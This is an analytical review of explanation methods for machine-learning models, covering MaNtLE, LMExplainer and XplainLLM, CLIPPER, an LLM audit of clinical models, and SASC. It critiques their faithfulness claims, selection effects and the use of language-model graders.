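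A threshold of 35 working hours would have matched nine rows. The selection step can only choose among the sentences the model writes, and the model didn't write one with that threshold. The user therefore sees a rule about education, even though a rule about working hours fits the same rows better.

Selecting a rule also requires a program that can parse the sentences. The evaluation code that Menon and colleagues published is partly hard-coded for one income dataset, so anyone with a new table has to write some code before they can score rules the same way.

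### Fit on the shown rows and on new ones

Menon and colleagues tested MaNtLE on three datasets, where the tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a convict will reoffend, and whether a traveller will buy insurance. For each dataset, they kept the five most informative columns and trained four classifiers: logistic regression, a decision tree, a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. For each of the 12 pairs of dataset and classifier, they drew 100 sets of ten rows and generated an explanation for each set.

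LIME and Anchors explain single predictions, so the researchers used a procedure that picks explanations to represent the whole set. They also limited every method to 15 calls to the classifier. Averaging their results over the 12 pairs gives these figures, as percentages of labels matched:

| | Shown rows (fidelity) | Unseen rows |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Anchors | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| MaNtLE, greedy | 55.6 | 53.3 |
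| MaNtLE, beam search | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| MaNtLE, per-feature | 72.2 | 55.4 |

According to the abstract, MaNtLE's explanations are at least 11% more faithful than those of LIME and Anchors. The body of the paper gives 37% for LIME and 11% for Anchors. These are relative gains in the first column, where MaNtLE scores 72.2, LIME 52.7 and Anchors 65.0. MaNtLE's leads are 19.5 percentage points over LIME and 7.2 over Anchors.

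Anchors is ahead in the second column. Its rules predict unseen labels better than MaNtLE's per-feature variant in 8 of the 12 pairs, including all four classifiers for reoffending. Three of MaNtLE's four wins are on the income data. The per-feature variant scores between 51.1% and 60.5% on unseen rows, compared with 50% for random guessing. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that always gives the most common label, which could well have scored above 50%.

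Most of the difference between MaNtLE's two columns probably comes from the selection effect seen with the cooking-app rule. Over all 12 pairs, switching from greedy to per-feature decoding adds 16.6 points on the shown rows and 2.1 on unseen ones.

A rough calculation shows how far luck alone could go. Take five rules, one per column, and suppose that each is right 55% of the time on any row, independently of the others. The number of labels that one rule matches out of ten then follows a binomial distribution. If *F(k)* is the probability that a rule matches at most *k* labels, the best of the five matches on average

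$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(1-F(k)^5\big)\approx 7.3$$

labels out of ten, or 73%. The per-feature variant scored 72.2%. This doesn't prove that its fidelity was all luck, since the model wrote its sentences after seeing the rows and the candidates weren't independent. But five rules hardly better than a coin would have produced about the same score, so the score is very weak evidence that MaNtLE found out how the classifiers behave.

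### What the call limit does to LIME

LIME normally fits its weights to thousands of altered copies of an input, but under the limit of 15 calls it got one copy per row, which is too few to estimate five weights sensibly. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this is the likely cause of LIME's poor result on unseen rows, 50.6%. The 37% lead over LIME therefore comes from a setting where LIME barely works. Anchors was also restricted, to five training rows, but performed better.

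The justification for the 15-prediction limit is that models such as GPT-3 are expensive to call. Needing few predictions can help. An applicant-rights group with only ten past decisions and no access to the lender's system could use MaNtLE but not LIME. But the classifiers in the test are small programs that label thousands of rows in moments, so their users have no reason to stop at 15. The limit makes more sense for an expensive language model, though MaNtLE can explain one only when it is labelling rows of a table.

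In the paper's conclusion, Menon and colleagues are more cautious than in the abstract, describing MaNtLE as more faithful than LIME and "comparable in faithfulness to Anchors".

### More rows and more columns

Menon and colleagues also tried giving MaNtLE more data. Its input can hold only ten to twelve rows, so they drew eight subsets of ten from a larger collection, generated explanations from each subset and kept the explanation that best matched the labels in the whole collection. They did this for the four income classifiers, with collections of 10 to 1,000 rows.

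Fidelity and accuracy on unseen rows both rose for per-feature decoding. With many rows, its explanations were about as good as those LIME produces with its normal number of calls. Beam search did not improve, and Menon and colleagues conclude that the procedure works only if the candidates are varied.

The most likely reason for the gain is better selection, since the model still writes each sentence after seeing only ten rows. A rule that is right 55% of the time will match at least eight of ten labels about once in ten tries, but it will almost never match 800 of 1,000. A large collection therefore helps identify rules that matched the ten rows by luck. However, it requires getting the classifier's label for every row, which gives up much of MaNtLE's advantage over LIME.

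When Menon and colleagues raised the number of columns in the income data from 5 to 11, per-feature decoding still beat greedy decoding on the shown rows, but not on unseen rows. The chosen candidate may have fit the shown rows by luck, since more columns mean more candidates to choose from, but there are still only ten rows to choose them on.

### Explaining the data instead of the classifier

Another experiment in the paper compares MaNtLE's explanations with people's. CLUES-Real is a collection of real tables with explanations by crowd workers, who saw a few labelled rows and wrote down what seemed to determine the label. LaSQuE is a classifier that uses such explanations to label new rows, without training on that table. Menon and colleagues gave LaSQuE ten explanations from either MaNtLE or crowd workers and compared its accuracy on three tasks.

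| | Greedy | Beam | Per-feature | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a banknote genuine? | 50.6% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| Does a patient have liver disease? | 44.6% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Has the first player won at tic-tac-toe? | 63.0% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 66.1% |

With the best decoding method for each task, MaNtLE's explanations come within about 7% of the human ones in relative terms, and they do better on liver disease. In the introduction, Menon and colleagues describe them as "as helpful as human-written explanations". That is fair for these three tasks, but even with the human explanations, LaSQuE was right about liver patients less than half the time. The result also depends on how well LaSQuE uses explanations, and Menon and colleagues report that another model, FLAN-T5-XL, did worse with the same kind.

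More importantly, the experiment has no target classifier. The labels record whether a banknote was actually genuine or a patient was ill, so LaSQuE's accuracy measures whether an explanation helps with the task. If a classifier wrongly called every worn banknote a forgery, an accurate explanation of it would include that error and lower the score. CLUES-Real therefore gives some evidence that MaNtLE can pick up patterns from a few rows, but it doesn't test whether MaNtLE can describe a model's mistakes.

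### Where the rules go wrong

MaNtLE's failures are clearest on the artificial tables, where the true rule is known. It rarely joins two conditions. For one table with the rule "If aehw equal to no AND hxva equal to africas, then tupa", it wrote "If hxva equal to africas, then it is definitely tupa". This omits the condition on aehw and adds "definitely", so a reader would confidently predict "tupa" for rows where hxva is "africas" but aehw is "yes". Fidelity and accuracy on unseen rows both fell on tables whose rules combine conditions. According to Menon and colleagues, MaNtLE may never produce rules with three or more conditions, although its training templates included nested combinations.

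MaNtLE also never negates a label, so no output has the form "If …, then not 5". Quantifiers can partly make up for this, since "seldom 5" means much the same. For a table with the rule "If bgbs not equal to 4, then it is certainly 2", MaNtLE produced "If bgbs equal to 4, then it is seldom 2". A user who sorts rows into 2 and not 2 would make the same predictions from either rule.

Rules that use "certainly" tend to be more reliable than rules that use "sometimes", so users have some reason to pay attention to the quantifier. For the income and insurance classifiers, Menon and colleagues compared the quantifier in each explanation with how often the label occurred when the condition was met, and found a rank correlation of 0.78.

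MaNtLE is less reliable with numbers. It reproduced the rule "If pdsu lesser than or equal to 1014, then no" with a threshold of 1020. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because if no row in the input has a value between 1014 and 1020, both thresholds fit and no method could tell them apart. Other errors can't be explained this way. For the banknote data, one explanation is that a note is often fake if its kurtosis, a statistic computed from an image of the note, is at most 0.995. Another is that a note is frequently fake if its kurtosis is less than 9600. If all the notes have values anywhere near the first threshold, the second condition is always true, and the rule means only that notes are frequently fake.

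Menon and colleagues acknowledge these problems, writing that MaNtLE "suffers from hallucinations and lacks numerical understanding", so some of its explanations may be wrong. Invented patterns are especially hard to catch here because a user with only ten labels has no spare rows to test them on. MaNtLE also does not handle raw text, so it could not have explained the cooking-app judge from its blocked questions. Explainers for text classifiers work differently and need a separate account.

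The model may have been too small and its training too narrow. In a separate experiment with tables whose rules combine conditions, larger versions of T5 did better than smaller ones, and more training tables also helped. With 48,000 such tables for training, MaNtLE's explanations predicted 93.7% of unseen labels on new tables of the same kind, compared with 55.5% for a version that explains one row at a time in the style of WT5. But those tables follow a short rule. A neural network trained on income data may not, in which case even the best single sentence would fail to predict many of its answers. Menon and colleagues don't report how well the best possible sentence would have done, so part of the gap between 93.7% on artificial tables and 55.4% on real classifiers may come from limiting the explanation to one sentence.

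### The same job for a current model

A general-purpose language model can now read a table and write a rule without 25 days of special training. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) was an early attempt to have such models explain other models' predictions from examples in the prompt. According to its abstract, the results were similar to those of established post hoc methods. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated MaNtLE's test with a current model. In that test, the model is given ten rows with a classifier's labels, replies with one sentence and is scored on unseen rows. Two papers from 2026 come close in different ways.

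Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write rules from labelled rows, then score the rules on rows the model hasn't seen. Their eight datasets include the income data from the MaNtLE test. They use the true labels, so the rules for that dataset predict income rather than a classifier's output. The method could also use a target classifier's predictions as labels.

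CLIPPER builds a set of rules one at a time. In each round, the language model receives up to 100 rows, mostly ones that the existing rules handle badly, and writes one rule as a short Python function. A program then scores the rule on all the training rows, keeps or rejects it, and gives it a weight. To label a new row, the program adds up the weights of the rules that apply. In the main experiments, the language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model from Google.

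When both methods were limited to the same 100 rows per round, CLIPPER made fewer errors than a conventional rule search at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training rows, its average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for the search. When the search could use every row, it made fewer errors than CLIPPER beyond about 500 training rows. Adding some of the search's statistics to the language model's prompt put CLIPPER ahead at eight of the nine sizes.

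Three of Kumar and colleagues' results bear directly on MaNtLE's weak points:

- Asking for the complete set of rules in a single reply gave an error of 24.8% with 1,200 training rows, compared with 22.4% for the round-by-round version. Swapping the language model mattered less: six models, one of them a small open one, came within 1.5 points of each other on 250 rows.
- Showing the model 200 or 400 rows at once instead of 100 made the error slightly higher. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the model gets worse at estimating statistics as the sample grows. Trouble with numbers has evidently outlived T5, and CLIPPER works around it by leaving the counting to a program.
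- Replacing the names of columns and values with meaningless identifiers raised the error from 22.7% to 23.8%. The language model had been using what it knew about the world.

The last result is good for predicting incomes but may be a problem for explaining a classifier. A model that associates degrees with higher pay may write that rule for a classifier that predicts the opposite, and the rule will look reasonable to readers. MaNtLE's random column names partly protected it from this. A current model would need either disguised column names or a check against the classifier's own labels.

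Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, also use a target's predictions, but their explainer can request any number of them. They trained eight models on records of stroke patients and made 24 copies, each with a deliberate flaw, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined all 32 models without being told which had flaws. It could run calculations and query a model on many invented patients at once. Each query returned a continuous score, which gives more information than the labels MaNtLE receives.

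MaNtLE only observes examples and cannot choose its own inputs, which is a disadvantage. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had language models infer hidden programs, formal languages and equations, and found that the models did better when they could choose their own test inputs than when they only observed examples.

GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula for each stroke model, and the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores on patients from a later period. A simpler formula fitted by the researchers accounted for 95.9%. GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. But the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a script written to detect such flaws found every one.

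Its formulas had a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in a formula that long at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less accurate. MaNtLE's rule has a single condition, which anyone can read but which predicts little better than chance. The percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly, but both methods face the same trade-off between length and accuracy.

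Unfounded claims have not gone away either. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the model that were too small to count, but 164 reports (15% of the total) described something the check could not find in the model. Liu and Yang recommend that a program test every claim on the model before a person reads it. They could do this because they had unlimited queries, but MaNtLE's user could not, having only ten labels and no way to get more.

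## Does LMExplainer explain the language model it is attached to?

LMExplainer mostly explains the answers of a combined system, made by joining the language model to a newly trained network, rather than those of the language model alone. Chen and colleagues, who built LMExplainer, report that RoBERTa-large alone got 70.19% of test questions right and the combination got 77.31%, so the two must disagree on at least 7% of the questions. It is also doubtful how well LMExplainer explains the combination, because a GPT model writes the explanation from a short list of concepts, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether those concepts determined the answer.

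### From a question to five concepts

One example in the paper comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The question asks what a person is doing when they sit quietly and their eyes move. The options are "reading", "meditate", "fall asleep", "bunk" and "think".

LMExplainer first looks up the words of the question and the options in ConceptNet, a knowledge graph with 799,273 nodes and about 2.5 million edges. Each node is a concept, and each edge is a named relation between two concepts. For the same question, PathReasoner, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues compare with theirs, found a chain in which "quietly" is related to "quiet", "quiet" is found at the location "a library", and a library is used for reading. LMExplainer collects the concepts within two edges, or hops, of the ones in the question and options.

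Many of the concepts this search retrieves have nothing to do with the question. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which describes the question-answering system whose design LMExplainer follows, gives "holiday" and "river bank" as examples of off-topic concepts. LMExplainer therefore computes a relevance score for each concept from the language model's embeddings of the question and the concept, and keeps the 200 concepts with the highest scores. Someone who can only send text to the model and read its reply can't carry out this step, because they don't have access to the embeddings.

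The 200 concepts and their relations go into a graph attention network. This network represents each node as a list of numbers and updates the list several times with information from the node's neighbours. An attention weight sets how much each neighbour contributes. The weight of neighbour *j* for node *i* is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(a(h_i,h_j)\big)}{\sum_{l\in N_i}\exp\big(a(h_i,h_l)\big)}$$

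Here *h* stands for a node's current list of numbers, *a* is a trained function that turns a pair of nodes into one score, and *N* with the subscript *i* is the set of node *i*'s neighbours. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights around each node add up to 1. Suppose that "reading" has the neighbours "library", "glasses" and "war", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update is

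$$h_i^{\text{new}}=f\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ij}\,m_{ij}\Big)+h_i$$

where *m* is the message from *j* to *i*, which depends on the neighbour's numbers and on the relation between the two, and *f* is another trained function. LMExplainer does this in five layers, so information can travel up to five edges.

Another small network then scores each option using the language model's embedding of the text, the final numbers from the graph and the attention weights, and the highest-scoring option is the answer. Chen and colleagues train all these parts on questions with known answers, adjusting the language model's own weights at the same time.

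Finally, LMExplainer ranks the concepts by attention and keeps the top five. In the example, these were, in order, "quiet chattering mind", "not making sound", "mind focuses", "glasses for people with poor eyesight" and, oddly, "war".

A GPT model receives this list with the question, the options and the chosen answer. It first writes why the model being explained chose that answer, then why that model did not choose the others. In the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-3.5 wrote that someone with moving eyes is probably doing something visual, and that the glasses make reading the most likely answer. It rejected meditation and sleep because they involve closed eyes or a still mind.

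Most of the explanation comes from the question and from common knowledge. It clearly uses only the fourth of the five concepts. The top concept, "quiet chattering mind", would fit "think" at least as well as "reading". None of this explains a GPT model's answers, because the answers being explained come from the graph network joined to either RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 340 million parameters, or Llama-2-7B.

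### Whose answer is it?

Chen and colleagues call the graph a surrogate, but LMExplainer learns from the correct answers in the dataset. If RoBERTa-large gets a question wrong, training pushes the combination away from RoBERTa-large's answer. LIME, by contrast, fits its linear model to the target's answers, including the wrong ones, because the linear model is meant to imitate the target.

| | CommonsenseQA test accuracy |
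|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 70.19% |
| RoBERTa-large with LMExplainer | 77.31% |
| Llama-2-7B alone | 78.24% |
| Llama-2-7B with LMExplainer | 77.36% |

For RoBERTa-large, the 7.12-point difference means that the combination is right and RoBERTa-large alone is wrong on at least 7.12% of all questions. The two therefore give different answers on at least that share. The share could be much higher, since RoBERTa-large may also be right where the combination is wrong. If the two shared no errors, they would disagree on 52.5% of the questions. Chen and colleagues could have measured the disagreement by running both models on the same questions and counting the matching answers, but they report no such count.

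The LMExplainer paper presents the higher accuracy as a benefit of the method. In one of its comparisons, removing the "interpreting component" lowered test accuracy by 5.35 points, and the paper concludes that this component matters most for accuracy. The gain is useful to someone building a question-answering system, but a post hoc explanation is supposed to leave the target model's answers unchanged. A component that changes so many of them is doing more than explaining. The paper itself confuses the two models at one point, where it gives RoBERTa-large an accuracy of 77.97%. That is the combination's score on the development questions, a separate set used while building the system. RoBERTa-large alone scored 74.28% on them.

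With Llama-2-7B the accuracy barely moved, so the same argument shows only that the answers differ on some minimum share of the questions, and that minimum is below 1%. The combination may nearly always repeat Llama's answer, in which case the graph may contribute very little and a concept from it is unlikely to be the reason for the answer. Or the answers may differ often, with the gains and losses cancelling out. A count of matching answers would help here too.

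One could fairly reply that the target is the combination of language model and graph network, since RoBERTa-large can't answer multiple-choice questions until someone adds an answering layer and trains it. The instructions to the GPT writer describe the target this way, as a language model "augmented with a graph attention network". A hospital choosing a new system might well prefer one with a knowledge graph inside. But explaining the combination doesn't help anyone who wants to know why a model already in use gave a particular answer, such as the developer whose cooking question was blocked. This leaves a narrower claim to examine, that the top-ranked concepts are the reasons for the combination's answers.

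### Do attention weights give reasons?

The case for reading attention as explanation starts from the update formula, in which the weight multiplies the neighbour's message. A neighbour with a weight of zero therefore adds nothing to that node in that round. Yasunaga and colleagues argue that one can extract a reasoning process from QA-GNN as a piece of the knowledge graph. They also have some evidence that the graph network helps answer questions. On questions with a negation, QA-GNN improved on a language model without a graph by 4.6%, compared with 0.6% for earlier combinations of a language model and a graph.

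Jain and Wallace took the opposing view in their 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*. Chen and colleagues cite it and repeat a similar warning from a later survey. They respond by putting the attention on concepts in a graph instead of on single words. This makes the weights easier to read, but it doesn't show that a concept with a large weight affected the answer.

The formulas give several reasons for doubt. Since the weights around each node add up to 1, a node's only neighbour gets a weight of 1 however irrelevant it is. A large weight also adds little if the message it multiplies is close to zero. After a few rounds, the numbers at "glasses" also contain information from the concepts around it. And the language model's embedding goes straight to the final scoring step, so the combined model could output "reading" without using the graph. Chen and colleagues don't give a formula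 for turning weights between pairs of nodes into a ranking of single nodes, so it is hard to tell whether the ranking accounts for any of this.

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined three systems of this type, including QA-GNN, using a pruning method that removes the parts a network doesn't need. QA-GNN's test accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 73.41% before pruning and 73.57% after. Pruning removed nearly all of the layer that reads in concept embeddings and of the layer for relevance scores, and thinned out the layers that compute attention weights. The network still needed the information about types, meaning which relation an edge stands for and whether a node comes from the question, an answer or elsewhere in the graph.

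Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler network that keeps a single number per node and in effect counts the edges of each type. It has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the older networks, yet it outperformed them on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The network does not use the meanings of the concepts, so swapping the labels "glasses" and "war" in the retrieved graph would not change its graph score. A list of influential concepts would badly misdescribe how such a system works.

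In Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, the researchers left the trained networks alone and damaged the facts. They trained question-answering systems with ConceptNet, froze them and then altered or deleted almost every edge in the graph. These are the accuracies for a system called MHGRN:

| Version of ConceptNet | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
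|---|---|---|
| No graph at all | 53.41% | 62.00% |
| Original | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.00% | 67.60% |
| Each relation replaced with the least likely one | 52.22% | 67.60% |
| Unlikely relations chosen by a program trained to keep accuracy high | 55.52% | 67.70% |

On OpenBookQA, the system did almost as well with ten edges as with 2.5 million, so the graph's facts can't be why its answers improved. The CommonsenseQA results favour the graph more, because simple damage to it removed the whole benefit. But a graph full of unlikely relations still kept just over half of the benefit, as long as a program had picked them carefully.

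Neither study tested LMExplainer, which appeared later. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it scored about five points higher than QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA, so it may use the graph differently. But it reuses QA-GNN's main parts, including the two-hop search, the 200 concepts and the attention, so anyone who reads the ranking as a list of reasons needs to show that it is one. A direct test would be to delete the top five concepts from the graph, see whether the answer changes, and repeat this with five low-ranked concepts. Chen and colleagues removed whole components of the system to measure the effect on accuracy, but they report no test of this kind.

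Raman and colleagues also took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and showed three people the ConceptNet path that received the most attention for each answer option. The raters scored the paths' relevance to the question and answer from 0 to 1. The average was 0.08 for CommonsenseQA and 0.11 for OpenBookQA, although the raters agreed with one another only slightly. These ratings suggest that the raw output of such a system usually looks irrelevant to people. They don't settle whether the paths are faithful, because an odd-looking reason can still be the real one, as with the newsgroup headers in the LIME paper.

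### A story for any list

LMExplainer's readers rarely get that impression, because a GPT model turns the raw output into an argument, even when the argument is strained. In one example, the language model wrongly answered "Clean room", and its top concepts included "Place Baseball", ranked first, and "Subway". "Place Baseball" fits another of the options, "Go out to play", rather well. The GPT model instead treated baseball as an activity that leaves a mess to clean up. It then dismissed "Go out to play" on the grounds that playing means starting something new, while the language model was focused on tidiness.

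The writer does the same with correct answers. For another question in the paper, about what might happen if someone sets a cup on a table carelessly, the combination correctly chose "spillage". Its top concepts were "cold day", "careless", "past can", "quite possible" and "written document". According to the explanation, the person is careless and "it's quite possible that they've spilled things in the past". The question mentions no history of spilling things, and the writer seems to have made one up from "past can" and "quite possible". Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate this explanation. Both responses noted that some or all of the concepts seemed unrelated to the question, but both models still agreed that the explanation was accurate.

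Part of the trouble is that the model writing the explanation receives only a list of concept names. ConceptNet also records how the concepts are related, but the list leaves this out, so the model has to supply the relations itself. If LMExplainer's network resembles the ones that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the omitted relations affected its output most and the concept names least.

Chen and colleagues give two arguments for the method. The first is that its explanations are grounded in a public knowledge graph, so a reader can look up the concepts and the writer has less room to invent. This is an advantage over a free-form self-explanation, but it applies only to the explanation's claims about the world. A reader can check in ConceptNet whether people use glasses for reading, but not whether the combination chose "reading" because of glasses, which is what the user wanted to know.

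CommonsenseQA also makes grounding look easier than it is. Raman and colleagues point out that its creators built the questions from ConceptNet, so even a random piece of the graph is fairly likely to share some concepts with a question. ConceptNet probably contains less relevant information for a specialised question, such as why a safety filter blocks a recipe.

The other argument is that the choice of writer hardly matters. Chen and colleagues gave the list for the sitting-quietly question to Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the three explanations from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. They conclude that the writers mainly act as "translators" of the reasoning process.

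One question is very little evidence for that. The explanations all mentioned sitting quietly, moving eyes and glasses, but the first two are in the question. All three writers were also given the answer, "reading", and the same instruction to defend it, so they might have produced similar texts from any list. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by giving the writers five random concepts. If the explanations had been just as fluent and similar, that would show that the list had little influence on the prose.

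### A grader that recognises right answers

LMExplainer checks its own explanations with the LM Debugger, another language model (GPT-4-turbo in the experiments). The debugger receives the question, the options, the chosen answer, the top concepts and the explanation. It grades the explanation from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, completeness, minimality (whether it leaves out everything unnecessary) and accuracy. It can also suggest improvements to the model.

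Chen and colleagues tested it on 20 questions from CommonsenseQA. With a cutoff of 3, the faithfulness and accuracy grades each perfectly separated the combination's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the debugger works, because users can use it to judge when to trust a prediction.

The result suggests that the grades don't measure faithfulness. Suppose the combination did choose "Clean room" because of a link between baseball and mess, and the explanation described this correctly. The explanation would be faithful and should get a 5, even though the answer is wrong. If explanations of wrong answers always get low grades, the grades depend on the answer. Developers also most need faithful explanations when the answer is wrong, because they can't fix a mistake using a false account of its cause.

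The debugger's instructions help explain the pattern. They cast GPT-4 as an expert on the model and on a version of it that is always right, and they define a grade of 1 as equivalent to a model with 0% accuracy and a grade of 5 as equivalent to one with 100% accuracy. GPT-4 can answer most of these questions without help. A grader that knew the answers could get the same perfect result by ignoring the explanation and giving a 5 when the model's answer matched its own and a 1 when it didn't. Chen and colleagues don't compare the debugger with such a grader.

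The debugger also cannot check faithfulness, because it does not receive the attention weights, the embeddings or the combination's other answers. It gave the "Clean room" explanation 1 out of 5 for faithfulness on the grounds that the text attributes abstract thought to a system that works with statistical patterns. That criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the explanation about reading glasses.

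Explanations of wrong answers may in fact be less faithful, for instance because the network's attention is more scattered when it makes a mistake. Twenty questions are too few to show this, because if the combination did as well on them as it usually does, only four or five of its answers were wrong.

### What XplainLLM changed

*XplainLLM* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group at the language-processing conference EMNLP, presents a dataset of 24,204 explanations. That is exactly two for each of the 12,102 questions that Yasunaga and colleagues count in CommonsenseQA, one for RoBERTa-large and apparently one for Llama-3-8B. Each entry contains the question, the model's answer, 50 ranked concepts, the "why" and "why not" texts and the debugger's grades.

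The method is nearly the same as LMExplainer's. Chen and colleagues again train a graph attention network together with the language model's embeddings, rank concepts by attention and have GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the text. The answer still comes from the graph network and the language model combined. The expert and crowd-worker ratings are the same figures as in the LMExplainer paper, so the dataset adds no new human ratings.

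The main addition is human review, in which people read every explanation and send it back to the writer for another attempt if they find an inaccuracy or discrepancy. This should remove factual errors and confusing sentences. But the reviewers can't see why the network preferred one answer, so they have no way to spot a false reason that sounds sensible. The review therefore makes explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

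The sample entry in the paper suggests that it doesn't remove odd reasons either. In the entry, John cares for Lucy but can't express it, and the model correctly answers that Lucy finds him "unfeeling". The top five concepts are "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis" (the origin of life from non-living matter), "sneerer" and "helpable". The explanation is more candid than the subway story in stating that the concepts "seem unrelated at first", but it still connects three of them to the answer. It doesn't discuss "delay" or "abiogenesis" further. The debugger scored the explanation 4 out of 5 for faithfulness.

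Chen and colleagues also use the XplainLLM dataset to get explanations from closed models such as GPT-4, whose embeddings nobody outside the company can read. A program finds the questions in the dataset that most resemble the new one and puts their explanations into the prompt as examples. The closed model then writes its own explanation. This works with black-box access, but the result is a self-explanation in the style of LMExplainer. The examples contain information about how RoBERTa-large or Llama-3-8B, each with a graph network attached, answered other questions, but nothing about GPT-4. Where the dataset has several explanations for a question, the program picks the one with the best debugger grades, which may well favour explanations of right answers.

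To test the approach, they chose 20 questions that tend to make models invent things, and GPT-4-turbo graded the explanations of five models with and without the examples:

| Model | Faithfulness grade without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.67 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70 | 3.75 |

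The paper describes the explanations written with examples as more faithful, but the grade fell for two of the five models. Some of the changes are also tiny. A difference of 0.05 over 20 questions is one grade point on one question. GPT-4-turbo, which was grading itself, gained the most. The grader is a language model without access to the target's workings, so even a large gain could mean only that the explanations had become more convincing to GPT-4-turbo.

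Other researchers nonetheless treat the dataset as a standard of quality. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) lists XplainLLM among eight benchmark datasets for training and measuring explanations. According to the survey, the dataset combines questions with triplets from a knowledge graph (two concepts and the relation between them), and these triplets "ensure transparency". But Chen and colleagues' published format has fields only for the names of the concepts and for the two texts, not for the relations. A model trained on these entries would learn, like the GPT models that wrote the explanations, to argue from a list of loosely related words to an answer it already has.

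## Can one language model discover and describe the patterns in another's behaviour?

A language model can describe patterns in another model's behaviour if they are simple and appear in the texts being tested. In one test on functions with known answers, a 2023 method called SASC recovered the hidden topic 88% of the time when it had suitable texts to work from. In other tests, language models missed narrow topics and small exceptions. A description of a general pattern predicts how the target will respond to new texts, so a program can check it. This is an advantage over LMExplainer, whose writer only had to justify an answer already given.

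### Propose and test

The basic procedure has four steps. For the judge behind the cooking app, with invented numbers, it could go like this:

1. The developer sends the judge 500 messages and records the verdicts.
2. A language model reads some of the blocked and allowed messages and proposes descriptions, such as "blocks requests about cutting up bodies" and "blocks questions about fish".
3. For each description, a language model writes 20 new messages that fit it and 20 that don't. A program could also pick them from a large collection.
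4. The judge gives its verdicts on the new messages. It blocks 16 of the 20 about cutting up bodies, 3 of the 20 about fish and 2 of the 20 in each comparison set. The developer keeps the description about bodies and drops the one about fish.

A MaNtLE user who has ten labels and can't make further queries can't carry out the last two steps. If a language model invents a plausible but wrong reason, these steps also keep it from reaching the developer, although testing it wastes some queries. Published methods differ in how much of the procedure they follow, and several never test a description by sending the target a new text.

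### How SASC scores a description

SASC, short for Summarize and Score, follows all four steps. It explains a function *f* that takes a text and returns a number, such as the probability a judge gives to "harmful". Singh and colleagues cut a collection of texts into three-word phrases and run every phrase through *f*. They then draw 30 phrases at random from the 50 with the highest values, so that the result doesn't depend too heavily on the top few. GPT-3 reads the 30 phrases and writes five candidate descriptions of what they have in common.

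For each candidate, GPT-3 also writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the description (Text⁺) and half unrelated (Text⁻). The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

where 𝔼 is the average and σ is the standard deviation of *f* over the original collection. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score, along with the score itself.

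Suppose *f* is the judge's probability of "harmful", with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the top phrases include "cut its head", "slit the belly" and "stabbed him twice". Three of the candidates might do as follows:

| Candidate | Average on related sentences | Average on unrelated sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into bodies | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Violence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
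| Preparing food | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

SASC would return "cutting into bodies". The average of 0.65 could come from all ten related sentences scoring about 0.65, or from six scoring 0.95 and four scoring 0.20. In the second case, the judge responds to something narrower, perhaps cutting into animals but not surgery.

The formula also doesn't measure coverage. If the judge responds just as strongly to poison, "cutting into bodies" doesn't score lower for leaving poison out. A candidate as narrow as "beheading fish" would win with a score of 4.0 if its sentences averaged 0.80. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only what produces the strongest responses, and that it assumes a short description exists.

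SASC can also be slow. A million words of text contain up to a million different three-word phrases, and SASC has to call the target once for each. Singh and colleagues suggest sampling the phrases to save time, but a sample may leave out the ones that matter.

### Recovering known topics

To find out how often SASC is right, Singh and colleagues built 54 functions with known answers. Each function has a hidden keyphrase, such as "related to math", and returns higher values for texts whose embeddings are closer to the keyphrase's embedding. The researchers read SASC's descriptions and counted those that meant essentially the same as the keyphrase.

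| Setting | SASC | Same method without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from texts on the hidden topic | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Heavy random noise added to the function's output | 68% | 46% |

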